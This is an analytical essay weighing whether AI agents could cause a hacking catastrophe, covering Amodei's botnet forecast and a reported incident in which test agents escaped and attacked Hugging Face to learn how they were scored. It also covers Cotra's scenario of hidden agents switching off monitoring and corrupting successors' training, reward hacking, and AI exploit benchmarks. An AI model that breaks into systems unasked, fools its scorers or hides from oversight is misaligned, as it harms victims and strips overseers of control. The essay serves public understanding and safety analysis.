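# Rogue AI Hacking as a Catastrophe Scenario, and What Cybersecurity Practice Says About It

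## The claim and the terms it depends on

Rogue AI hacking means an AI system breaking into computers without authorisation. The possibility became a matter of public dispute on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay urging the AI industry to slow down. In July, a large group of AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had escaped from a test at Anthropic's rival OpenAI and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026) granted that the episode hurt no one and cost little. But he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents more capable than July's, and about as misaligned, might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet". Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers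 want from it, and a botnet is a network of hijacked machines. He estimated the potential damage at hundreds of billions of dollars, and expected the scale to keep growing if AI became more powerful without guardrails.

Counted from the day of publication, the window runs from 12 March to 12 September 2027, so the forecast is still open. It may be hard to score even afterwards, because Amodei called it a worry and it concerns what a swarm could do if one as misaligned as July's exists. If nothing happened by September 2027, that would not refute the forecast. Press summaries were blunter. CBS News, in *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*, wrote of "rogue AI agents", though the word "rogue" does not appear in the forecast. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, shortened the window to half a year in the opening.

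The warning had been growing since January, when Fortune (2026) reported an Amodei essay on a future population of millions of AI copies, which "would have a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. By June Amodei was saying that the risks to cybersecurity were already real and that serious risks from AI autonomy "may not be far behind". The September essay added a date and a dollar figure in one sentence of a longer argument about policy. The essay proposes outside evaluators with employee-like access inside AI companies, then coordination among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed within hours that the industry needs to "pace the frontier". His post, as Franzen quotes it, endorses the pacing and the evaluators but does not mention a botnet.

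*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports skepticism among security practitioners. Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, called the idea of a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that people who tell such stories never show how they get from concept to reality. Others doubt that a swarm could get the computing power to keep running. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify pointed out that the internet runs across disparate networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" means operationally. But Rahul Madduluri, co-founder of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars in damage, since they would only need to compromise a few widely used software providers.

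Dhamani's question shows that the forecast combines two separate outcomes, taking over the internet and doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack on a handful of suppliers might do that much damage without taking over most of the internet, and a botnet with a foothold in nearly every network might sit idle and do little damage. Madduluri's remark supports the damage figure but gives almost no support to the takeover.

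### How an intrusion works

*Common cyber attacks* (2016), a guide from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), divides most attacks into four stages. In the survey stage, the attacker gathers whatever information is available about the target's people, software and equipment. In the delivery stage, the attacker gets into a position to use a weakness, for instance by emailing a harmful attachment or connecting to an online service. In the breach stage, the attacker uses the weakness to gain unauthorised access. In the last stage, which the guide calls "affect", the attacker does what they came to do, such as copying secrets, redirecting payments or shutting systems down.

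The first access is rarely enough. An intruder who controls one employee's account can pose as that employee to reach other systems, and an intruder with an administrator's account can search the network for other machines and seize them. A capable attacker also tries to establish a lasting presence that is harder to detect and remove, which is presumably what Amodei means by "persistent". Defenders may block an attack at any of these stages, and a determined attacker may repeat them many times.

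How much preparation an attack needs depends on whether the attacker is after a particular victim. According to the British NCSC, preparing a targeted attack on one organisation can take months. In an untargeted attack, the attacker goes after as many devices as possible, expecting some of them to have a weakness. A botnet covering the internet would need the reach of an untargeted attack, but it might take targeted attacks to breach the best-defended networks.

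A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not intend. An exploit is a working way of using a vulnerability. Finding a vulnerability does not guarantee an exploit, and it can be hard even for specialists to tell in advance whether a given flaw is usable. OpenAI's July test demonstrated this by accident. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, explains that some of the agents had impossible tasks because no one could exploit the specified software through the specified vulnerability.

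A patch is a change to software that removes a vulnerability. It protects only those who install it, which can take schools, hospitals and water systems years. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet fixed. Official definitions differ. The British guide stresses that the maker is unaware of the flaw, while the definition in the New Zealand NCSC's *Rarangi kupu Glossary* depends only on whether a patch exists. The name comes from the number of days developers and defenders have known about the problem. According to the British NCSC, zero-days were selling for hundreds of thousands of pounds in 2016, so they tended to be used by attackers with money and skill.

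A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. The Conversation gives Conficker, which infected Windows computers, as a common example. More recently, researchers at the security firm Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could hijack accounts on the messaging service WeChat and spread to the victims' contacts without anyone clicking on anything.

A worm is one way to build a botnet, a group of many hijacked machines under common control. The New Zealand NCSC lists internet modems, personal computers and storage devices among the machines that attackers use to send spam, flood websites with traffic or hide where an attack comes from. *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (Ortutay, 2026), an Associated Press report, explained Amodei's botnet differently, as "a network of AI bots linked together with malware".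 The difference matters because a hijacked modem can take orders from an AI model running somewhere else but cannot run a frontier model itself. In the usual sense of the word, a swarm could control a vast botnet while its own models still ran in one data centre, where somebody could switch them off.

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions on a computer over many steps. It runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei imagines future systems working this way on one assignment for hours, days or weeks. Developers commonly test agents in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep what runs in it away from other systems. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. A company that serves a model from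 its own computers can watch what customers do with it and cut them off, but nobody can do that with a downloaded copy. Sabin reported that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, described a number of cases in which malicious users ran into Claude's safeguards and moved to open models.

### Who or what is doing the hacking

People use "rogue AI hacking" for situations that have little in common beyond the break-in. In misuse, a person decides to attack and uses the AI system as a tool. The harm may be great, but the AI is doing what its user wants. In September 2026, researchers at Google and Anthropic described new cases of misuse in which state-backed and criminal hackers automated their attacks with swarms of agents.

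An agent may also overstep while pursuing a task that someone did assign. The leading example is the July attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined. OpenAI had given them the goal of passing a test, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how it scored them. Nobody had told them to break in, and METR found that they joined despite recognising that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks.

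The third possibility is an AI system that pursues a goal no developer or user set. This version is familiar from fiction, and it is the one behind Amodei's January remark about AI taking over the world. Ortutay reported that sceptics note the agents in the 2026 incidents were pursuing goals set by humans, while other researchers find it increasingly plausible that an AI might break away and follow its own agenda.

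Defining "rogue AI" by authorisation is more useful than defining it by motive. A rogue AI is then an AI system that takes harmful actions nobody authorised, whether for a goal of its own or in reckless pursuit of an assigned task. This definition excludes misuse. Some experts reject the word "rogue" for July's agents. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, said that they "did exactly what they were trained to do" inside a badly secured sandbox. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the security company SentinelOne who also sits on an OpenAI advisory council on risk, called the episode negligence. Both may well be right about the cause, but negligence by the developer does not make the agents' actions authorised, and a victim such as Hugging Face suffers the same intrusion either way.

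Under that definition, Amodei's forecast concerns the less exotic kind of rogue AI. It assumes that misalignment stays at July's level and only capability increases, so it does not require an AI that aims to control the world. This makes the premise easier to accept, but the conclusion is harder to reach without such an aim. Agents trying to learn how a test worked had a reason to attack one company that might hold clues. The forecast includes no explanation of why a similar motive would lead a stronger swarm to seize the whole internet, and Sabin remarked on how few specifics came with it.

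Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, gave Ortutay a partial answer. He said that an AI system willing to bend the rules to reach its goals could arrange to run on outside hardware, where its developer couldn't unplug it, and could then spread by hacking more machines or getting money. Researchers call the result a rogue deployment, meaning copies of an AI system that run without the knowledge or control of the people responsible for them. If Aguirre is right, an agent with an ordinary assignment could produce a rogue deployment, as could one with an agenda.

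Which precautions help also depends on whether the threat is misuse or rogue AI. For example, a filter that refuses criminals' requests does not stop an agent that breaks into systems unasked. In a follow-up essay that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) tied misuse to the safeguards developers put on a model and how they test those safeguards. He tied loss of control to how carefully developers train the model, how well they can see what is going on inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong.

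### What would count as a catastrophe

The lowest of the three scales of harm is economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars, which is Amodei's figure. Losses of this size are severe, but a society can recover from them. Damage spreads widely partly because many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. In 2024 a faulty update from one cybersecurity company grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world, with no attacker involved.

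To cause mass death, an intrusion would have to do physical harm faster than people can restore service or find substitutes. That harm would come through the electrical grids, water systems and transport that Ortutay lists among the possible targets. The forecast for 2027 does not include deaths.

Permanent loss of human control is more severe than both. It means that people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems and have no way to regain that power. OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, but only for several days, and the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended. A rogue deployment that survived every attempt to remove it would be much worse, but it still wouldn't amount to permanent loss of control if people could keep running their institutions despite it.

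One of these outcomes does not necessarily lead to another. A worm could do enormous economic damage with no AI system controlling it afterwards, and an AI system might quietly escape human control without causing any financial loss at first. Evidence that AI agents can do expensive damage is therefore only weak evidence, by itself, that they could kill millions or escape control permanently. Public arguments about "taking over the internet" often shift between the three outcomes without distinguishing them.

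### Realism and openness

The first question Amodei's warning raises is whether the scenario is realistic. Agents would have to break into systems, spread, keep control of what they seized and do harm on one of the three scales. Agents that can break in may not be able to do the rest.

The other is whether the security profession's preference for openness reduces the risk or adds to it. Security researchers usually publish the flaws they find, so that makers fix them and owners know to act. The British NCSC described the danger of this in 2016, long before AI agents could hack: once a zero-day becomes public, attackers develop reusable ways of exploiting it, sometimes within days, and every machine without the patch is exposed. Publishing made sense as long as defenders could usually patch before too many attackers were able to exploit the flaw. An AI system that turns a published flaw into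 an exploit within hours would make publishing riskier, unless defenders had one that could find and repair flaws just as fast.

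## The argument from network intrusion to catastrophe

For a break-in by an AI system to end in catastrophe, five things have to be true:

1. The AI system can break into well-defended systems.
2. It tries to, without authorisation.
3. Its access grows faster than defenders respond.
4. Its control survives discovery.
5. Its control turns into harm on a catastrophic scale.

All five have to hold for the same AI system in the same episode. That requirement is easy to overlook because the evidence for them tends to come from different systems. A model skilled enough to break into a bank may be too large to copy itself to other machines, and a worm that reaches millions of home routers may be unable to do anything except spread.

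The premises also depend on different people. An AI company has the most influence over whether its model tries to break in, because it decides how to train the model and what to ask of it. Whether the intrusion grows and survives depends partly on defenders, who can stop it without anyone changing the AI. Whether control leads to mass harm depends on what a society has connected to its networks and how well it copes when those networks fail.

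Events in the summer of 2026 provided evidence for the start of this list, but much less for the rest. In *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, Sourbut (2026) distinguishes four kinds of incident. AI systems have already done two of them, breaking into outside computers and breaking out of test environments. The other two, full escape from a developer and infiltration of an organisation from the inside, remain hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be near.

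July's attack on Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI systems trying to break in unasked. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the Institute for Security and Technology matched it to two warning signs of losing control of an AI system. These are acquiring resources without authorisation and goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues a goal its developers did not intend. But the circumstances were unusual, because OpenAI had set the agents hacking tasks and, as Sabin noted, had turned off their safety classifiers, the filters that normally catch dangerous behaviour. Agents given ordinary office work might never have tried to break in. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the attack, said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face* that her team couldn't check this by rerunning the test with other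 kinds of task, because OpenAI had withdrawn the main model involved.

The number of hijacked machines grows exponentially if each one leads, on average, to more than one further hijacking before somebody cleans it up, and the outbreak dies out if the average is below one. Defenders can therefore stop an outbreak by slowing the spread or speeding up the clean-up, and they don't have to be perfect at either. Very simple software has outpaced defenders before. *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* (Azhar, 2026) describes a worm that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released in November 1988. Within a day it infected some 6,000 computers, a tenth of the internet at the time. Many machines collapsed under the load, and some institutions disconnected themselves for days, but the worm gave Morris no lasting control over anything.

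Surviving discovery is harder than staying hidden. An AI system survives discovery if people who know about it still cannot shut it down. An intruder that depends on one server loses everything when defenders find that server, but one that has copies in many places, or controls the tools defenders use to look for it, may lose a few machines and keep operating.

Getting from control to catastrophe may be the step that takes the most work. According to Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, starting a rogue deployment could be easy, but causing a catastrophe takes serious work. An AI system would need to take either a few actions far beyond human ability or a very large number of less remarkable ones, and each additional action gives people another chance to notice. A rogue deployment matters because it removes the safety measures that would otherwise catch those actions.

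Hacking can also do a lot of damage without causing a catastrophe. Sourbut puts the worldwide cost of cybercrime and malicious software at trillions of dollars a year and calls it largely manageable. If that figure is right, Amodei's figure of hundreds of billions would be a bad addition to losses the world already absorbs, although losing that much within a week would do far more harm.

### The outward route

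In Amodei's scenario, AI spreads from its developer's computers to hijacked machines all over the internet. The scenario depends on all five premises, but Amodei argues for only some of them. To show that AI systems try to break in, he cites July's swarm and similar, less severe incidents at other companies, including his own. He urges every leading developer to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. To show that AI systems could break in and spread, he points to the pace of progress, which he thinks has sped up drastically since about the summer because AI increasingly helps to build the next generation of AI. He assumes without argument that the AI would keep control of the machines after being discovered, and that this control would lead to harm.

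Anthony Aguirre's idea of an AI system moving to outside hardware better explains how control might survive. Aguirre told Ortutay that the system could run on the computers of a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power. He said nobody would turn it off, either because it was paying for the service or because the paying customers did not know it was there.

An AI system that can rent computers may not need to break into well-defended systems, at least at first. Defenders looking for intrusions would see only a paying customer. But the AI would need income to pay the rent, and a provider that became suspicious could close its account. Hijacked computers cost nothing to use and have no account to close, though their owners may notice that something is wrong. An AI system that used both rented and hijacked computers would be harder to remove than one that relied on only one kind.

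Critics of the outward route focus on computing power. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told Sabin that an ordinary botnet is cheap to maintain, whereas a swarm needs models and computers to run them. A company can cut off attackers who use its model, and those who switch to an open model must still pay for computing. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that escape is unrealistic because today's best models need huge data centres. Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman replied in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (October 2026) that small models may soon be able to copy themselves across cheap household devices, with no central point to shut off.

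That reply helps the premise about survival but weakens two others. A model small enough to run on a television box is likely to be a much weaker hacker than the models behind July's attack. Its numbers might also take days to double, by Zhou and Freeman's estimate, which gives defenders time to respond. Small models could serve as a foothold for seizing bigger computers, a possibility Anthropic raised, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). But they would then have to break into data centres, which are hard targets for a weak hacker.

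Aguirre is also cautious about whether an escape would lead to serious harm. He told Ortutay that an AI system might have no clear motive to hack a hospital. He finds it easier to imagine people using AI to attack critical infrastructure, for ransom or in a conflict between states. Such misuse does not require an AI system to escape or to survive discovery. His argument that an escape could last and his argument that AI could cause serious harm therefore concern different scenarios. To connect them, someone would have to explain why an escaped system would attack anything beyond what it needed to keep running.

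### The inward route

Cotra's scenario begins instead with a rogue deployment on the AI company's own computers. Agents that had gained an employee's access could start new agents, instruct them and switch off the monitoring. No human would know about the new agents, because no human had launched them. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that there might be 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 of them, using too little of the company's computing power for anyone to notice easily.

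The rogue agents would then tamper with the systems meant to detect them. Meanwhile the company would keep buying computing power and training new models, which the swarm could try to recruit. It might simply send a new model instructions for joining or, with deeper access, corrupt the model's training data to make it loyal from the start. More capable recruits would hide the deployment better and enlarge it. As the company handed more of its research and operations to AI, it would unknowingly be giving that work to the swarm, until the swarm in effect controlled how the company built its later models. Governments and armed forces might by then depend heavily on those models, and Cotra thinks the swarm might be able to seize power over these institutions too.

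The five premises are easier to satisfy here in some respects. Agents that do a company's research already work behind most of its defences, so they have less to break into. The company provides the growth by buying computers and delegating work to the agents. The final harm comes from institutions relying on systems they no longer control, so it doesn't require an attack on an electrical grid.

But the premise about survival is harder to satisfy, because the company knows where its data centre is. As Redwood Research pointed out, the company can shut down the whole site if necessary, which nobody can do to copies scattered across the internet. An inside deployment would therefore have to stay hidden until the company, or the governments depending on it, would no longer be willing to switch everything off.

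Cotra nevertheless considers inside deployments more likely than outside ones to end in a full takeover, because a model inside an AI company has access to far more computing power than one that has escaped, and new models appear inside the company every few weeks. Redwood's essay adds that a company may be able to catch a model being copied out of its data centre by limiting how much data can leave, but that this does nothing about a model running without permission inside. The essay also mentions sabotage of successors' training as a possible exception to the rule that catastrophes take many actions, since an AI system might manage it in a few steps. Corrupting a new model's training data, one of the swarm's options in Cotra's sequence, would be sabotage of that kind.

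The two routes can also be combined. Cotra suggested that rogue agents unable to copy themselves out of the company might set up an open-weight model on outside computers and instruct it to help them.

A rogue deployment could have helped the July agents cheat. Each agent had one task and a limited budget for it, whereas extra agents without a budget limit could have worked full time on ways to cheat. Cotra thinks the swarm would probably have started some if it had found an easy way. She saw signs of instrumental convergence, the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same useful things, such as computing power and access. This part of the argument stays close to what the investigators observed, but the next part is more speculative. A colony of agents set up to help others cheat on a test would have to turn into one devoted to its own survival and growth. Cotra expects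 something like evolution to cause this change, but nobody has observed it in a rogue deployment.

Staying hidden might also be difficult. The July agents were indiscreet, and a later group that gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster on 19 July drew so much attention that security staff quickly shut it down. Cotra finds this comforting but thinks it may be accidental and could easily change. The agents had read that an automated scorer would check their work, so they focused on fooling the scorer. She believes that if they had read that people would check it, they would probably have tried just as ambitiously to fool them. This is plausible, since the same models can reason well about human behaviour in conversation, but no experiment has tested it.

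Cotra also thinks a rogue deployment could hide easily in a busy AI company. AI agents make so many ordinary mistakes that investigators might take sabotage for another one. Her own team relied heavily on an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts of July's attack, and she said the team had no real protection against the model lying or deliberately doing a bad job. If companies rely mainly on AI systems to investigate other AI systems, a swarm that had corrupted the investigating systems could survive even a serious search.

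In August 2026 Cotra estimated that agents would likely be capable of the first step, a covert and lasting rogue deployment inside an AI company, within six months, or by about the end of February 2027. In the podcast she called this "quite likely" unless companies dramatically improved their security. She also said that it might already be possible, and that she had neither the expertise nor the inside view to settle the question.

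This concerns only what agents could do, not what they will do, and it covers only the first step of a long sequence, so it is not a forecast of an AI takeover in six months. The later steps depend partly on how soon AI systems take over most of the work of AI research, which Cotra is very unsure about. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed her, guessed that this might not get fully under way until the 2030s but still found the scenario worrying. Cotra granted that slower progress would give people more chances to discover a rogue deployment, but she was not confident that they would, even if the sequence took twice as long.

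### Damage without rebellion

Bruce Schneier, a veteran writer on computer security, thinks AI could do great damage without rebelling against anyone. His essay *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026), published in November, is based on a talk he gave that August at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. It defines a hack as something a system permits but its designers neither expected nor wanted. By that definition people can hack a tax code, with loopholes as the vulnerabilities and tax avoidance schemes as the exploits. Schneier expects AI to find and use such openings in all sorts of social, economic and political systems.

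The mechanism is an incomplete instruction. People never state every condition on what they ask for, and other people fill in the rest from context, so someone sent to fetch coffee doesn't buy a coffee plantation. An AI system may satisfy the words of a request in a way nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. One researcher tried to train a robot vacuum cleaner not to bump into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back to detect collisions.

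Schneier's more serious example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which human engineers programmed cars to recognise an emissions test and behave differently during it. Regulators caught the company in 2015, after the trick had gone undetected for years. Schneier suggests that an AI system asked for an engine that performs well and passes the test might invent the same trick, and that the programmers might accept the result without realising it was a cheat. He considers this accidental cheating worse than people deliberately asking an AI to find loopholes, because "we might never know it happened".

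This variant needs far fewer of the premises. The AI system must be good at finding openings, and the total damage must be severe. The system doesn't need to spread between machines or survive attempts to remove it, because people installed it on purpose and see no reason to remove it. It also needs no goal beyond the one somebody gave it. If "rogue" is defined by a lack of authorisation, some of Schneier's cases still count, because nobody authorised the harmful action, but cases where the system uses a loophole that the rules allow are harder to classify.

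Schneier's claim is easier to believe than Amodei's because it has fewer premises, but it supports a different conclusion. Volkswagen's cheating did harm for years before people found and stopped it. Such damage could be very large, especially if many organisations used the same AI system and it found the same loophole for all of them. But Schneier's mechanism gives no reason to think that people would lose the power to correct it, and almost no support to the idea of a takeover of the internet.

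### Showing the steps

Greg Notch complains that nobody shows how a malicious swarm would get from concept to reality. He told Sabin that people can invent endless science-fiction plots "if you don't have to show your predicates", meaning the claims on which the story rests. His objection is about the burden of proof, so it holds even if all five premises later turn out to be true.

The objection succeeds against Amodei's sentence about the botnet, since he didn't set out the steps. It is weaker against Cotra, who has described a sequence that other people can examine and criticize. But describing a step doesn't show that it can happen, and most of hers are supported only by argument. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reported the 2026 International AI Safety Report's conclusion that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. To do so, AI would have to become much better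 at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut it down. Most of these abilities affect whether an AI could keep control after being discovered, and Amodei gave no argument for the premise that it could.

But nobody can answer Notch completely. Fully demonstrating that a swarm can cause a catastrophe would require causing one, and publishing a detailed plan would help attackers. Researchers can reasonably test each step by itself in a closed environment and then ask whether the steps fit together. Zhou and Freeman's experiments on small models are an example. The reactions reported by Geo News suggest that a partial demonstration still leaves much room for disagreement. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's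 Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought it reasonable to consider AI models spreading by themselves, but warned against treating the scenario as a prediction. She said its likelihood is unknown: "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed".

Other practitioners doubt that an attack has to go perfectly to matter. Jack Nelson, head of security at the software company Ivanti, told Sabin that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could cause meaningful disruption. He is probably right, but agents that fail at one of the five steps may cause a lot of disruption without causing a catastrophe.

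### Multiplying the steps

Two people can agree about every premise and still disagree widely about the whole argument, as a small calculation shows. Its numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows the real ones. Axios reported that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20%, said that anyone giving such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

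If an AI system makes one attempt, and each of the five steps has a 50% chance of succeeding regardless of how the others turn out, the chance that all five succeed is 1 in 32, or about 3%. A sceptic can call the scenario unlikely based on this calculation alone.

Suppose there are twenty such attempts, also independent. Each has a 31 in 32 chance of failing, so the chance that all twenty fail is (31/32)^20, or about 53%. That leaves about a 47% chance that at least one succeeds. Somebody who expects many attempts can therefore accept the sceptic's figure for each one and still be alarmed.

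But suppose every attempt has to get past the same defence, such as a way to cut rogue agents off from computing power, and there is a 95% chance that this defence is sound. If it is sound, it stops every attempt, so the total chance of catastrophe cannot exceed 5%, however many attempts there are.

The answer depends heavily on whether the steps are independent. There are good reasons to doubt that they are, some of which raise the overall chance and some of which lower it. Within one attempt, success at one step probably makes success at the others more likely, because a model that is good at breaking in is likely to be good at spreading and hiding too. If breaking in has a 50% chance, but success there raises each of the other four steps to 80%, the chance for a single attempt is about 20% instead of 3%. Success at one step can also make another less likely. On the outward route, the large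 models that are best at breaking in are the least able to run on stolen hardware.

Attempts also affect one another. Defenders learn from failed attacks and fix the weaknesses the attackers used, which makes the next attack less likely to succeed. But attackers can learn too. The agents that gained administrator access on 19 July had found the message board left by the earlier swarm, and built on its work to complete a cheating scheme that Cotra had not seen the earlier agents complete. If each failure makes the next attempt more dangerous in this way, multiplying fixed odds would understate the risk.

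Numa Dhamani's point about disparate networks is a strong argument against a takeover of all of them, since an attacker would have to beat many different defences and could fail at any of them. But for an attacker who needs only one or two important victims, the same variety offers many chances to find a weak defence. If those victims are suppliers whose software is widely used, a single success can open thousands of networks, and their defences are no longer independent.

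The variety of AI models matters for a similar reason. Agents built on the same model are likely to share its skills and blind spots, and perhaps its readiness to join a conspiracy. Patel argued in the interview that a greater variety of models might make one more likely to report the others. Cotra doubted that open models could keep the most advanced models in check, because the open ones would be much less capable.

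Even counting the attempts is difficult. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, about 700 of them, shared a message board and divided the work among themselves, so their attack was much closer to one attempt than to 700.

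## What tests show about AI hacking ability

The premise that an AI system can break into well-defended systems is the one of the five that researchers can test most directly. They set up a target that nobody depends on, tell a model to break in, and see how far it gets. This doesn't show whether the model would have tried without being told to, which is a separate premise.

The strongest result so far dates from November 2026. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, two OpenAI models took over the hardest simulated company network the institute had ever built. The result's significance is easier to judge by comparison with earlier, simpler tests, several of which are now too easy for the best models.

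### Capture-the-flag puzzles

A capture-the-flag puzzle hides a piece of text, the flag, in a small computer system that has a weakness. Anyone who exploits the weakness can read the flag, so scoring is simple. Human hackers have long competed to solve these puzzles. Each puzzle tests a narrow skill, such as attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code.

The AI Security Institute has a suite of 96 narrow tasks like this and uses 70 of them for comparisons with older models. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* sorts those 70 into four levels. The lowest has 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience, and the highest has 8 that usually require someone with ten years' experience in the field. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's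 Claude Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Cybench, a public set of 40 puzzles from four competitions, no longer distinguishes between the best models. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the puzzles Anthropic gave it, and both Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview solved 100%, according to notes on Anthropic's results titled *Section 3*. Epoch AI, a research group, found that scores near the maximum had caused confusion about how Mythos Preview compared with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits, but this was hard to see until researchers released harder benchmarks.

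### Finding flaws in real software

An attacker who can't count on a planted weakness has to find a real one. *CyberGym* (2025) tests a restricted version of this skill, using 1,507 known flaws from 188 software projects. The agent gets a description of the flaw and the unpatched code, and has to produce an input that triggers the flaw. Because the description tells the agent what to look for, a high score is better evidence that a model understands code than that it can discover flaws. Mythos Preview has nearly reached the ceiling on this test too, according to a summary of Epoch's analysis on jc-aiwiki.

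Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, has a test suite called FrontierCyber. Each challenge gives the model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and an objective. Irregular plants no flaws and suggests no approach. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the Easy challenges, 30% of the Medium, 39% of the Hard and none of the Elite. Irregular assigns these labels in advance by predicting the difficulty, and the higher score on Hard than on Medium suggests that the predictions are rough.

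During the test the model found several zero-days, including flaws in a widely used database system, a common browser and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular had turned off one of the browser's protections, and an attacker would have needed another flaw besides the one the model found to take over an ordinary installation of the browser.

In 2025 it was still news when AI found real flaws. In June, an automated system from the start-up XBOW reached the top of the US leaderboard at HackerOne, a platform through which companies pay outsiders to report flaws. In August, Google announced the first 20 flaws found by its Big Sleep agent, with a human expert checking each report before it went out. The same month, the US defence research agency DARPA finished its AI Cyber Challenge, in which teams built systems to find and repair flaws that the organisers had planted in open-source software.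 The systems also found 18 real flaws. By late 2026 the number of newly found flaws had become a problem in itself.

A model's ability to find flaws doesn't always improve along with its ability to exploit them. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 had become better at identifying vulnerabilities but remained far behind Claude Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Such a model may be more useful to a defender, who only needs to know where the flaw is, than to an attacker.

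### Turning flaws into exploits

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measures exploitation alone, using 898 flaws from real software. Of these, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 are in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, and 193 are in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent starts with a description of a flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to build an exploit that runs code without permission. A hidden flag proves that it succeeded, and an AI judge checks that it used the assigned flaw rather than an easier one.

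The team tested seven models in the spring of 2026 with the target software's usual defences switched off, then repeated the successful tasks with those defences on. The last column below shows each model's estimated total cost divided by its number of successes with defences off, so it includes money spent on failures.

| Model | Exploits, defences off | Exploits, defences on | Cost per success |
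|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 157 | 45 | not published |
| GPT-5.5 | 120 | 21 | $259 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 | 3 | $423 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15 | 0 | $1,303 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 | 0 | $675 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 | 0 | $436 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | $1,435 |

Even the best model failed on more than four-fifths of the tasks, and ordinary defences stopped 71% of the exploits it built. The models differed most on the kernel tasks, where GPT-5.5 solved 22, Mythos Preview solved 12, and no other model solved more than one.

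These figures probably understate what the models could do. When Wang and colleagues gave Mythos Preview six hours per task, it kept producing new exploits well after the two-hour mark, whereas Opus 4.6 had stopped making progress within 30 minutes. The models also succeeded on different tasks, and all the runs together, including the longer ones, solved 239. The strict scoring also excludes many break-ins that would matter just as much to the owner of a hacked computer. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, but 69 of them didn't count because it used a flaw other than the assigned one. Sometimes an agent looked for another flaw because it had concluded that the assigned one was useless.

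However, the 157 may be slightly inflated. Anthropic helped run the Mythos Preview experiments, and only a Claude model judged them. In a check against human experts, the judge got 56 of 58 cases right, and both errors gave credit for an exploit of the wrong flaw.

Newer models score much higher. GPT-6 Astra reached 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If OpenAI used all 898 tasks, that is about 380 exploits, far more than the spring models' combined total of 239. However, OpenAI may have allowed more time or money. Anthropic reported in September that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitGym and almost all of its other hacking tests. Mythos 5.2 followed in November. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that it was better at finding vulnerabilities and less likely to break out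 of its test environment.

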